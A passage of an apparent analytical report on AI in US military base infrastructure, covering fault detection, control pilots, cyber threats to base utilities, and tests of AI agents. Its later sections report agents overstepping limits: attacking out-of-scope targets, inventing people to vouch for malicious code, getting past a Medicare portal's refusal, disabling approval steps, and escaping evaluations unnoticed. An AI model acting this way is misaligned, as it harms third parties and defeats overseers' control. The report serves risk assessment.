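The Navy attributed each stage of the disaster to human error, and its second investigator named the plastic pipe as another cause of the November spill. Automatic pumps also contributed. In May they moved the fuel to a place nobody thought to check, and in November they may have helped move some of it into the ground. Both times the pumps ran as intended, but in a situation their designers had not fully considered.

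### Volt Typhoon and the utilities around bases

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state. China denies the charge. In a February 2024 joint advisory with allied governments, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI confirmed that the group had been inside the office networks of several organizations in communications, energy, transport and water, including some in US territories such as Guam. In some cases it had kept its access for at least five years.

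The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war, because its targets and behavior didn't fit ordinary espionage. They said it could tamper with server room cooling or disrupt energy and water controls. In one confirmed case, the intruders had moved from the office network to a control system.

Guam matters because Andersen Air Force Base and Naval Base Guam are there, and both would be important in a war over Taiwan. But the advisory described access to civilian organizations, and did not report that a base had lost power or water. It is an inference that intruders in a utility's office computers could ground aircraft. They would have to get from those computers to the controls that run the equipment, then cause an outage that operators can't quickly reverse by hand and that outlasts the base's own generators and stored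 water.

A base with 14 days of backup power might be able to ride out such an attack much as it would a storm. But an intruder, unlike a storm, can choose the day. It could wait until the base's generators were down for maintenance, or disable the water supply along with the power. The agencies haven't published the underlying evidence, so outsiders can't judge how close the group came to being able to do either.

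Less skilled groups have already disrupted small utilities. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies warned that pro-Russian activists were getting into poorly protected control devices at water, energy and food facilities. The attacks were cruder than Volt Typhoon's and generally had less effect, although the agencies reported some physical damage. DoD's ban on access from off the base should make a base's own systems harder to reach, but it doesn't apply to the city water company outside the base.

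### An AI-assisted intrusion at a water utility

In January 2026, an unknown intruder used commercial AI models to break into the office network of a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. The same campaign compromised 11 government organizations, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Another security company, Gambit Security, had recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials and asked Dragos to analyze the part about the utility.

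Dragos' *AI in the Breach* attributes most of the technical work in the intrusion to Anthropic's Claude. The intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of control systems and had not asked Claude to look for them. Claude identified one server as a gateway to the utility's operational equipment, rated it a valuable target and tried to get in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had entered the control system. No base was involved, and the published account doesn't mention any interruption to the water supply.

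Dragos concluded that the AI had not invented any new technique against control systems, but had made the systems easier to notice and cut the time needed to find them to a few hours. It also said it was not seeing AI carry out disruptive attacks on such systems by itself. Dragos sells monitoring for control networks, so it benefits from advising that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough. Its finding that the attack failed is more credible because it doesn't help the company sell monitoring. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice to water utilities, relays the same findings and should not count as separate confirmation.

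The intruder directed the AI throughout, unlike the cases discussed later, in which agents exceeded their instructions. Many control systems have been hard to attack partly because few intruders understand them, but this intruder didn't need to. Base engineers can therefore no longer rely on a chiller controller being too obscure for an ordinary criminal to recognize. The barriers that kept the intruder out at Monterrey are still worth having, and the intruder could not have taken this route at a base whose control system has no connection to the office network.

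### Estimating a rate from a few cases

After Red Hill, the commander of the U.S. Pacific Fleet recommended a review of all 48 fuel sites that the Navy manages worldwide. He warned that the Navy could not assume Red Hill was an outlier. Red Hill was unusual in having enormous tanks directly above a source of drinking water, but broken sensor links, unmaintained pumps and unclear ownership could occur at other sites too.

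The rate of such accidents can't be estimated precisely from one case. If, for illustration, Red Hill was the only accident of its kind at those 48 sites in ten years, the best estimate would be one accident per 480 site-years, or about 0.2% per site per year. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.005% to 1.2%, with the upper bound more than 200 times the lower. Even that wide range holds only if the sites are alike and every such accident becomes public.

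Intrusions are even harder to count than accidents. Red Hill became a public scandal because families could smell fuel in their kitchens, but an intruder who only wants to keep access tries not to be noticed. The Monterrey case became known because researchers found the intruder's own files. DoD would probably classify a successful intrusion into a base's power or water controls, and a base that doesn't review its logs might never detect one. So the lack of a published case is weak evidence that none has happened.

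It is better evidence about attacks that shut off a service, since a base would almost certainly notice a day without water. GAO's count of utility disruptions for fiscal year 2013 is old and incomplete, but it suggests that ordinary breakdowns and bad weather have interrupted service at bases far more often than intruders have. A group saving its access for a war would not appear in such a count until the war began.

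## Where AI is already used in base infrastructure

Most of the AI in US base infrastructure looks for ordinary faults, such as a leaking valve or a fan that runs all night, and alerts a person. It rarely controls anything. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Energy Management and Information Systems Technology Transfer* (2025), written with an Army Corps of Engineers laboratory, reports that building analytics software on military bases rarely exerts control. The clearest exception is an algorithm in Army Reserve buildings that adjusts air conditioning by itself.

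The table sorts the main projects by how much authority their software has. Some involve little or no AI, but they show what an AI agent would have to connect to.

| Project | What the software does | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Reserve central system | Monitors and adjusts more than 325 buildings | Supervisory, mostly through human operators | Deployed and growing |
| Machine learning on Army Reserve data | Flags odd energy use and possible faults | Advisory | Demonstration reported in 2025 |
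| Real-time optimization for the Army Reserve | Adjusts cooling systems to save energy | Supervisory, and direct for some equipment | Pilot at 30 sites |
| Language model at an unnamed base | Points to likely electrical faults | Advisory | Pilot, later expanded |
| Fault detection at Beaufort and Hanscom | Flags heating and cooling faults | Advisory | Pilot in over 100 buildings |
| Tyndall dashboard | Shows building status and creates work orders | Advisory | Deployed in 155 facilities |
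| Fort Huachuca dashboard | Would show utility status and predict maintenance | Advisory | Planning |
| MOSAICS | Detects attacks on control systems | Advisory, with automated response planned | Prototype in Navy use |
| "Sentient fortress" | Would isolate substations and reroute power | Direct | Imagined for 2040 |

### One system for more than 325 buildings

Army Reserve centers are scattered across the country, and many have no full-time staff. In 2015 the Reserve set up a working group to find a way to run them remotely, which led to the Enterprise Building Control System. The system now covers more than 325 buildings, according to Bradford (2026), in *Army Reserve Enhances Remote Monitoring Program, Signs New Centralized Contract*. The Reserve wants it to cover 500 by 2028 and has signed a five-year, $30 million contract to connect more.

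*Army Reserve Approaches Realtime HVAC and O&M Optimization with Niagara*, which Johnson and McKay presented at a software conference in April 2024, describes the system when it was much smaller, with 135 buildings and 1,296 meters in fiscal year 2023. Johnson and McKay work for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which helps run the system for the Reserve. Authorized staff can log in from anywhere on the Army Reserve's network to change a building's schedule or set points. The software also checks incoming data against prewritten rules to find faults such as a leaking chilled-water valve, a failed temperature sensor or a chiller that switches on and off too often. The opening screen lists the most valuable repairs first and shows every place where someone has overridden the automatic controls.

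These rules can be simple and still be useful. One adds up a water meter's 15-minute readings each hour and sends an e-mail if the total passes a threshold. Johnson and McKay give the example of a toilet that leaked about 22,000 gallons one Saturday and damaged the rooms below enough to require major renovation. Johnson, Goddard and Chapple describe the same kind of alarm on 23 water meters at a Reserve training area.

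Operators can also test equipment remotely. If they suspect that an outdoor air damper has jammed, they can trigger a test that moves the damper, records whether the air temperature behind it changes, and reports a pass or fail.

DoD's security criteria prohibit access to a control system from off the base, but the Reserve built its system to provide that access. Neither Bradford nor Johnson and McKay explain how officials reconciled the two, though an authorizing official can tailor the criteria. There is a good case for doing so in unstaffed buildings, where remote access can reveal problems such as a leaking toilet. The case is weaker for buildings that host critical missions, which Bradford lists among the priorities for expansion. An agent with access to the central system could also repeat one mistake in hundreds of buildings, a risk discussed later in the failure analysis.

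### What machine learning added

The best-documented test of AI on a base system used the Reserve's data. DoD's Environmental Security Technology Certification Program (ESTCP), which pays for trials of new technology on military sites, funded the test. According to the project page of SERDP-ESTCP, the office that runs the program, connecting a building to the central system and tuning its controls had already cut the building's energy use by 5% to 30%, with an average of 14%. The planners expected machine learning to save another 5% to 10% and also hoped to reduce travel and contractors' repair visits.

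*Optimizing Facility Operations by Applying Machine Learning* (Ford, Wendel and colleagues, 2025), a report for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes four working uses of machine learning. The models labeled energy readings as normal or anomalous, predicted a whole building's expected energy use, flagged possible faults and ranked sites for energy projects. The inputs included energy readings, set points, weather and the size and location of each building.

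The team couldn't validate the fault detection, so the demonstration produced no reliable false-alarm rate. Project constraints also kept the team from acting on the models' findings, so nobody could measure savings or avoided maintenance, and the extra 5% to 10% is still a forecast.

Ford and colleagues also note that they didn't know whether the buildings were working properly when the models learned to predict energy use. A model trained on data from a faulty building may treat the fault as normal. One of Johnson and McKay's slides shows a supply fan that slows to 34% at night but never shuts off. If the fan had done this for years, a model trained on the building's past energy use would predict the waste and not flag it. A simple rule that fans should stop when the building is empty would flag it on the first night.

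Machine learning might still find combinations of small changes that no one has written a rule for. Testing that would require someone to check a sample of the model's alarms and a sample of the buildings it classified as healthy. The remote damper test could do part of this checking at low cost, since it shows whether a suspected fault is real. An AI agent could also use the test to confirm a diagnosis before requesting a technician, though it would then need permission to move the equipment.

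A larger pilot of fault detection has similar gaps. At Marine Corps Air Station Beaufort in South Carolina and Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, a vendor installed a device that copies data from the existing controls to a government cloud service for analysis. The current Air Force ban on cloud connections for maintenance would at least raise questions about this arrangement. The pilot was planned for six buildings but grew to more than 100, and it identified thousands of faults. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory doesn't report how many were repaired. The lab concludes that the pilot demonstrated the potential for a 15% energy saving, but its case study gives 15% as the target.

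Civilian evidence on savings is better. The laboratory cites a study of more than 6,500 commercial and public buildings in which users of fault detection saved 9% of whole-building energy on average and recovered their costs in two years. Those savings depend on people repairing the faults it detects.

### An algorithm that adjusts the equipment itself

Another ESTCP project lets software act without a person's approval. The software uses extremum-seeking control, which makes small changes to a system, measures the effect and keeps adjusting in whichever direction improves the result. The method needs no training data or model of the building. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory first tried it in two Reserve buildings, and by May 2026 the Reserve was testing it at 30 sites.

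One use of AI is controlling the economizer, a damper that lets cool outdoor air into a building to reduce the load on the air conditioning. A conventional economizer adjusts its opening by comparing readings from temperature and humidity sensors. A new algorithm can instead adjust it by tracking how far the cooling valve has to open to keep the building comfortable.

Let *u* be the damper's position and *J*(*u*) the valve opening that results. In simplified form, the algorithm tries a position slightly above *u* and one slightly below it, a distance *a* each way, and estimates the slope:

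[*J*(*u* + *a*) − *J*(*u* − *a*)] / 2*a*

Suppose the damper is 30% open. At 35% the cooling valve settles at 56%, and at 25% it settles at 64%. The slope is (56 − 64)/10, or −0.8, so each additional point of damper opening closes the cooling valve by 0.8 points. The algorithm opens the damper further and repeats the test. As it approaches the best position, the slope shrinks toward zero and the adjustments become small. On a hot afternoon the sign reverses because outdoor air adds to the cooling load, and the algorithm closes the damper to the minimum the designer set for fresh air.

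This avoids some of the problems caused by worn sensors, since drift in the outdoor thermometer no longer affects the economizer. But if the sun comes out between the two trials, the valve may open further for reasons unrelated to the damper, so the algorithm has to work slowly or average over many trials.

Bradford reports energy savings of "up to 30%" at the 30 test sites. That is the best result rather than the average, and she gives no comparison with similar buildings. The SERDP-ESTCP project page gives a more cautious energy estimate, a potential cut of more than 20% in cooling energy, but also a potential cut of up to 50% in the labor costs of maintaining and optimizing the systems. Both of the page's figures are expectations from before the project finished.

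The algorithm has supervisory authority when it changes a set point, such as the temperature of the air leaving an air handler, and direct control when it moves a damper. Yet it is much easier to approve than an AI agent would be, because it changes only one or two variables within a range that engineers have chosen and can't open another program, contact a vendor or start adjusting a different building. Its success is therefore little evidence of how safely a language model would do the same job.

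Like an agent, the method has the weakness of optimizing only what it is set up to measure. Johnson and McKay propose extending the method to chilled-water plants and boilers. If a chilled-water plant also cooled a server room, engineers would have to protect the plant's water temperature from the method, as they would from a supervisory agent, or include the room's cooling reserve in the quantity being minimized.

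### A language model at an unnamed base

The most detailed public account of a language model working on a base's infrastructure is *Leaning Into AI for Energy Systems Control*, published in spring 2026 by Mina Yousef, the energy manager at Camp Lemonnier, the US base in Djibouti. It describes a pilot at "a representative military base" with aging equipment. Yousef doesn't name the base or say that it is his own, and nobody has published an audit of the results.

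The project began with the base's electrical substations and medium-voltage lines. Engineers collected readings from meters and control systems, along with maintenance logs, maps and scanned drawings. They aligned the timestamps, filled gaps, removed spikes and labeled periods of peak demand or maintenance. One set of models then learned what normal operation looks like and flagged departures from it. A language model fine-tuned on the base's technical documents read the schematics and suggested likely fault locations.

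The whole system ran on isolated computers inside the base's network, which avoided the rules against outside connections. It displayed alerts on the base's energy dashboard, each with an explanation, a confidence score and a recommendation, such as which section of cable to inspect. For 90 days the energy and maintenance teams reviewed every alert, recorded the correct diagnoses and used them to adjust the models and their instructions. The team then extended the system to heating, cooling and other building equipment, where it found wasteful schedules and faulty sensors. After staff corrected these, energy use fell by more than 10% in the targeted zones.

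The review of every alert is the strongest part of the design. It should have shown the team what share of alerts were right, which another base would most want to know, but Yousef doesn't report that share or the number of faults the system missed. The 10% saving applies only to the targeted zones. If those zones used a fifth of the base's energy, the whole base would save about 2%. The account also doesn't show that the language model contributed to the saving, because prewritten rules like the Army Reserve's also look for bad schedules and failed sensors.

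Cleaning the data can also hide some of the events the models are supposed to detect. A spike in a voltage reading may come from a bad meter or be an early sign of a failing cable, and a filter might remove both. Comparing the readings with field notes, as the team did, would help only if a technician noticed something at the time.

The pilot's AI only gave advice. Yousef recommends starting with passive monitoring and allowing more automation as trust grows, after extensive testing. The future uses he lists include systems that learn by trial and error to balance electrical loads and dispatch generators. A 90-day record of correct diagnoses would be weak evidence that an AI is ready to do this, since spotting a fault is a different skill from deciding which building loses power.

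None of these projects lets a language-model agent change settings in a base's power, water, fuel or building controls, though a base could run such a trial without announcing it. The nearest announced use is in network defense. In August 2026 the head of Army Cyber Command said the command was pursuing AI-enabled agents that work alongside its cyber staff under human supervision, according to Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents* (2026).

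### Putting the whole base on one screen

Other projects try to show a base's separate systems in one place. The most advanced is at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida and grew out of the rebuilding after Hurricane Michael. Walker's *Real-Time Resilience* describes a platform there that connects building controls, intrusion detection and room sensors in 155 facilities. When something fails, the platform creates a prioritized work order and alerts the people responsible. One engineer told Walker that tracing a fault used to take hours. DoD has provided $20 million to install the platform at five more bases.

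An adviser to the Air Force's engineering center defended the added connections by arguing that disconnected systems are also risky, because they can fail without warning. Events at Red Hill partly support his argument, since the people responsible for the well there could not see what was happening with the fuel. Tyndall's designers also put each building on its own section of the network, so a failed link in one section doesn't take down the rest.

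Fort Huachuca in Arizona is at an earlier stage. *Army Materiel Command directs new infrastructure initiative at Fort Huachuca* (Epps and Rosario, 2026) reports that working groups met in April and May 2026 to plan a dashboard for power, water, gas and other utilities. One group is to identify the critical systems and predict maintenance needs, while others work on meters, networks and ways for old equipment to communicate with new sensors. The Army plans small pilots on the base before expanding the project elsewhere. Commanders would use the tool to make decisions, so its role would be advisory.

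A pilot there could show whether the meters work well enough. McClure reports in *Machine Learning for Predicting Annual Electricity Consumption of Unmetered Army Buildings* that the Army has central electricity data for only about 10,000 of its 78,000 buildings. He uses machine learning to estimate consumption in the rest. These estimates are useful for budgeting, but an agent deciding whether a generator can carry another building shouldn't treat an estimated load as a meter reading.

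### Detecting attacks with MOSAICS

MOSAICS (More Situational Awareness for Industrial Control Systems) is meant to defend control networks against intruders. It grew out of a need identified in early 2016 by two combatant commands, the DoD headquarters that direct military operations. *More Situational Awareness for Industrial Control Systems (MOSAICS)* describes the goal as automating the manual procedures for detecting, limiting and recovering from a cyberattack. The software records what normal traffic on a control network looks like, divides the network into sections so that an intruder can't move freely, and brings alerts together for the operators.

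The Navy assessed the prototype at a working site of its facilities command. Ghiringhelli (2025) reported in *Eye on the Grid* that in March 2025 officials hoped to write the approach into DoD's general building code, which would make it a normal design consideration for new facilities.

*MOSAICS*, a web page by Johns Hopkins APL, which leads the system's development, reports a 100% success rate in initial testing with fewer than 1% false positives. It doesn't give the number of attacks in the test. If there were 20 and the system caught them all, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. The false-positive figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. If it were 1% of 5,000 network events a day, operators would get 50 false alarms daily, perhaps for years before a real attack.

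Operators can dismiss 50 false alarms, although they may start dismissing real ones too. Software that responded to each alarm by cutting off part of the control network would cause more disruption than most intruders. Johns Hopkins APL says the system will eventually support automated and even autonomous response, so for now operators decide how to respond.

The Defense Logistics Agency plans to use AI to detect attacks on the control system at a facility. Humphrey, in *Cyber Digital Twin-Informed Zero Trust Architecture*, reports that the agency has divided the facility's network into sections and restricted which controllers may communicate with each other. The next steps are to build a simulated copy of the control system, stage attacks on the copy and train detection models on the results. Humphrey lists automated responses and language models that interpret alerts among the priorities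 after that. He warns that it is too early to assess the final effect, because the simulation and the AI are still only plans.

*Sentient fortress* (Duncan and Rosario, 2026), published by the Army, describes a much more ambitious use of AI than the current projects. In its imaginary scenario, a base in 2040 detects an attack on its power grid, isolates the affected substations and reroutes electricity to missile launchers within moments. This would require an AI system to control high-voltage equipment directly, which no current project has shown to be safe.

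### Too few people, and too few digital buildings

Staff shortages are the most consistent reason for these projects. Energy managers look after buildings they seldom visit, and DoD's packaged air conditioners often run badly because nobody has the time or training to tune them. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that shortages of energy managers, maintenance workers and IT staff also make the analytics hard to keep running, and that the Army Reserve's system needs dedicated staff.

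When technicians can't keep up with the software's recommendations, bases face pressure to let it carry out the simple ones itself. SERDP-ESTCP presents real-time optimization partly as a way around the lack of dedicated staff. Software can retune an air conditioner, but a technician still has to fix a leaking valve.

Saving money is a smaller motive. Energy takes about 2% of DoD's budget, and buildings account for about a third of its energy use. If building energy cost the same per unit as other energy, saving 9% in every building would be worth roughly 0.06% of the budget. That is several hundred million dollars a year, but it hardly justifies endangering a mission. Resilience is a better reason to accept some risk, provided the tools also work when the base is cut off. The Army's data chief for the Fort Huachuca project said its purpose was to help each installation function on its own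 during attacks and disasters.

Security approval slows all of this down. The laboratory documented projects that stalled while waiting for authorization and some that had to resubmit all their paperwork. IT staff on bases often don't understand control systems well enough to judge them, which contributes to the delays but is also a reason not to rush approval.

Old equipment is a bigger barrier than approval. The laboratory examined records of 56,622 Army buildings and found that 3,858, or about 7%, had digital controls. It rated 458 of those as highly ready for analytics that include fault detection, which is 12% of the buildings with digital controls and less than 1% of the full set. The more than 52,000 buildings without digital controls would need them before an AI agent could adjust anything there.

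## How AI agents have behaved in tests and in real systems

No base has published results from a language-model agent that can change settings, so the evidence comes from simulated plants and from agents doing other work. Some of it shows whether an agent keeps equipment running when something breaks, and the rest shows whether an agent does only what people have permitted. An agent could be good at keeping equipment running and still exceed its permissions.

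### Supervising a simulated chemical plant

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports the most detailed test of skill. Alhazmi, a researcher at the chemical company SABIC, put language models in charge of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have long used to compare methods. As in a microgrid, fast controllers hold pressures and tank levels at their set points, and a slower supervisor chooses the set points. If a pressure, temperature or level passes its limit, an interlock shuts the plant down, which engineers call a trip.

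The model worked only in the slower layer. Software called it when an alarm sounded and at regular intervals, and gave it a summary of the plant's condition, including how soon each pressure or level would reach its limit. The model had to return a diagnosis and one action. It could change a set point, switch on protective routines that engineers had already written, run an approved procedure, shut the plant down in an orderly way or do nothing. It could not move a valve directly. A separate program checked each proposal against fixed limits and simulated the larger changes before allowing them.

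Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise each time, for a total of 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours. Five scenarios needed no intervention, five would trip the plant under its basic controllers, and three involved a change of product that those controllers couldn't follow.

| Supervisor | Episodes within safe limits, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| None (basic controllers only) | 24 |
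| Advanced controller designed by engineers | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 |

An agent with a perfect score in 39 episodes could still have a true failure rate of up to 9%, at the 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is larger, because three runs of the same scenario differ only in noise. If each set of three counts as one trial, there are 13 independent trials and the upper limit is about 25%.

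A fixed table of rules, with no AI in it, also kept the plant within its limits. The protective routines provided most of the protection, and it was enough to switch them on when an alarm passed a threshold. The model was much better at explaining the problem, naming the true cause in all 15 of the episodes that would otherwise have tripped the plant, while the rule table did so in 2. An episode counted as correct if the model named the cause at any point, even if it later named a different one. These results support an advisory agent more than a supervisory one, since a base could get the same protection from rules that an engineer can read in full.

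Three of the 156 episodes that a model supervised ended in a trip. In one, Sonnet 5 at low effort mistook an imbalance in the raw materials for a sticking valve. In another, GLM-5.2 treated a disturbance that would have corrected itself as a serious fault, and its interventions drained a vessel. In the third, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the fault correctly and acted on it, but then caused the trip by replacing that diagnosis with a wrong one. Both GLM-5.2 failures developed through a series of actions that each passed the check. A limit on each set-point change wouldn't have stopped them.

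The models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action, and in 41 of those 42 the intervention did no harm. On a base, such needless interventions would add wear to valves and give the configuration board more changes to explain.

The models also depended heavily on what the summary included. An early version listed each product target and its measured value but not the gap between them, and Sonnet 5 left one product far from its target in all three runs. When Alhazmi added the gap, the model corrected the product every time. An agent whose data omitted a generator's fuel level would presumably also fail to refuel it.

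### Smaller models and a better kind of check

A base that has to run its agent on its own computers may need a smaller model. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested four smaller models on a simulated reactor and distillation column with failures such as stopped pumps and lost cooling. With no agent, 18 of 20 scenarios ended with the plant stopped. Three of the models, with a check on their actions, cut that to between 5 and 8.

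The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, stopped the plant in 13 scenarios when nothing checked its actions, in 7 when fixed rules limited what it could do, and in 15 when a second language model judged its actions. The difference between 13 and 15 could be chance in a sample this small, but there is no sign that the judge helped. Alhazmi's strongest model kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes even without checks. Checks are therefore most useful to a base that can only run a weak model, and they should consist of fixed rules.

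In four scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, the researchers found no single action that would have saved the plant. The best agents' five stops may therefore be close to the limit of what this kind of supervisor can do. A server room with a failed chiller and no spare would pose a similar problem.

Microgrid scheduling depends largely on arithmetic. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) includes a case study on scheduling electric vehicle charging at a site limited to 50 kilowatts. An agent that passed the numbers to a conventional optimization program matched that program's answer in every case. Language models that worked out the schedule themselves left 209 to 265 kilowatt-hours of demand unmet and sometimes exceeded the limit. The best possible schedule left about 28 kilowatt-hours unmet on congested days. On an islanded base, which runs disconnected from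 the outside grid, exceeding such a limit would mean overloading a generator.

All of this evidence comes from simulations that leave out much of what makes old buildings difficult. Alhazmi included no faulty sensors or valves and made no comparison with human operators. Vyas and Mercangöz did model some of these faults, but where they used a simulator to check actions, it matched the plant exactly, and no base could expect that of its own simulator. *Buildrix* (2026) cites a review of 66 studies of language models in heating and cooling that called for tests validated in real settings.

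### 122 runs in July 2026

Tests in the simulated plants couldn't show whether an agent would exceed its authority, because the interface gave it no way to do so. Most of the evidence on this comes from cybersecurity tests, in which agents can use a whole computer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes in its *Incident Report* a test in which it asked agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI, which made one of the models, says the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several that were off limits, but didn't specify how the agents were allowed to use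 the internet.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI found that no harm resulted, but said several cases came close to causing it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are rough because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

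On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the research systems and stopped every run within an hour. But the behavior had started on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, and there was no monitoring of the agents themselves.

AISI attributes the behavior partly to its own instructions, some of which wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules. The wording can't be the whole explanation, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI acknowledges that its test setup partly enabled the behavior, and it could not establish how far the model treated its targets as real. The July runs are therefore weak evidence of how often a model in ordinary use would do the same, but they show that it can happen without anyone asking for it.

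Earlier that month, AISI had reported that every model it tested on cyber tasks sometimes took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra and an automatic reply

In September AISI repeated the situation in a simulation. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an isolated environment without internet access, in which the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems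 were in scope, Astra still carried out such attacks occasionally.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated message telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. The same thing could easily happen on a base if an agent sent its requests to a maintenance ticketing system that acknowledges everything. It would be safer if the controller kept the action locked until it was approved, so that an acknowledgment alone could not allow it.

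OpenAI's own testing put the two models in the opposite order. In a test based on an earlier incident, OpenAI gave the models hard or impossible tasks without its production safeguards. Sol went beyond its authorized targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks were different and OpenAI was testing for a failure it already knew about. But the difference in order is a good reason not to apply either test's percentages to a chiller plant.

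Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 ordinary internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring raised 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, so an agent handling 50 tasks a day on a base would produce about 11 a year at the same rate. A flag isn't necessarily an accident, and the rate for plant operation could differ from the rate for coding. Still, a base engineer would recognize the kinds of behavior that were flagged. In one case Astra got around a production safeguard, in another it used a credential it had found to read messages, and in a third it turned off the approval step for each action and then scheduled an automation.

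### A refusal at an Australian portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia for an internal evaluation that wasn't a cyber test. On 18 June it reached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer, which refused it some information. The agent got around the block and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server.

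The portal was an old system that held no patient records. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The Australian government didn't detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing its agents' past activity, and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion. The inquiry will also examine why government systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In another case that year, Fortune (2026) reports, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

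An alarm doesn't help much if people dismiss it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to agents moving through the network but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

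### What carries over to a base

The cases differ from one another, and from a base, in ways that affect how much they can predict.

| | AISI, July | AISI, September | Medicare portal | An agent on a base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into a simulated network | Security test | Research on spending | Advise on or run equipment |
| Internet | Open | Simulated | Open | None, if the base follows DoD's criteria |
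| Cyber filters | Off | Off | Unclear | Depends on the model and how the base installs it |
| Who noticed | AISI's security team, up to three days later | The testers, who were looking for it | OpenAI, about two months later | Whoever reads the control system's logs |

The missing internet connection is the biggest difference in a base's favor. An agent with no route off the base can't write to strangers or break into another organization's server. But it could still misuse anything within reach, such as a technician's stored password or the engineering tools. Isolation fails through ordinary mistakes. Claude models broke into three organizations during Anthropic's cyber evaluations because a misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the internet, Help Net Security reports. A similar lapse involved contractors' laptops at Scott Air Force Base.

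The disabled filters matter less than they seem to because they are built to detect hacking. They would not flag an agent that raises a server room's set point or edits a controller's logic with tools its account can already open.

Running chillers is also much less likely to provoke misbehavior than breaking into networks, because an agent told to attack something has already been directed toward the behavior that worries people. The rate on a base should therefore be far below 29%, though it would not be zero. Besides the Medicare case, OpenAI found that its agents had cheated on tests that weren't about cybersecurity, including one that involved a protein database, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026).

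In several of these cases the agent had met an obstacle, such as a refusal or a task that looked impossible within the rules. Obstacles arise every day with base equipment. For example, an agent told to hold a room at 22°C may find that the valve is stuck and that the set point it wants to change is locked. In the simulated plants, the agent could then only try another permitted action or give up. An agent with a general-purpose computer and a broad account has other options, and none of these studies tested such an agent on a physical plant with a fault it couldn't fix. Until someone does, the safest inference is that much of the safety in Alhazmi's design comes from its narrow list of actions, even though removing the checks made no difference to his results.

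An agent running a base's controls would likely work on long tasks with weak monitoring. AISI's agents went unnoticed for up to three days, even at an organization that tests AI. At Cheyenne Mountain in 2016, nobody consistently reviewed the cooling system's logs.

### A hardened network in December

A test that AISI reported in December 2026 bears on how well the barriers around an agent would hold if it worked against them. AISI built a simulated company network that was meant to be difficult, with up-to-date protections and no deliberately planted weakness, and asked AI models to take administrative control of its most protected part. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*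 (2026).

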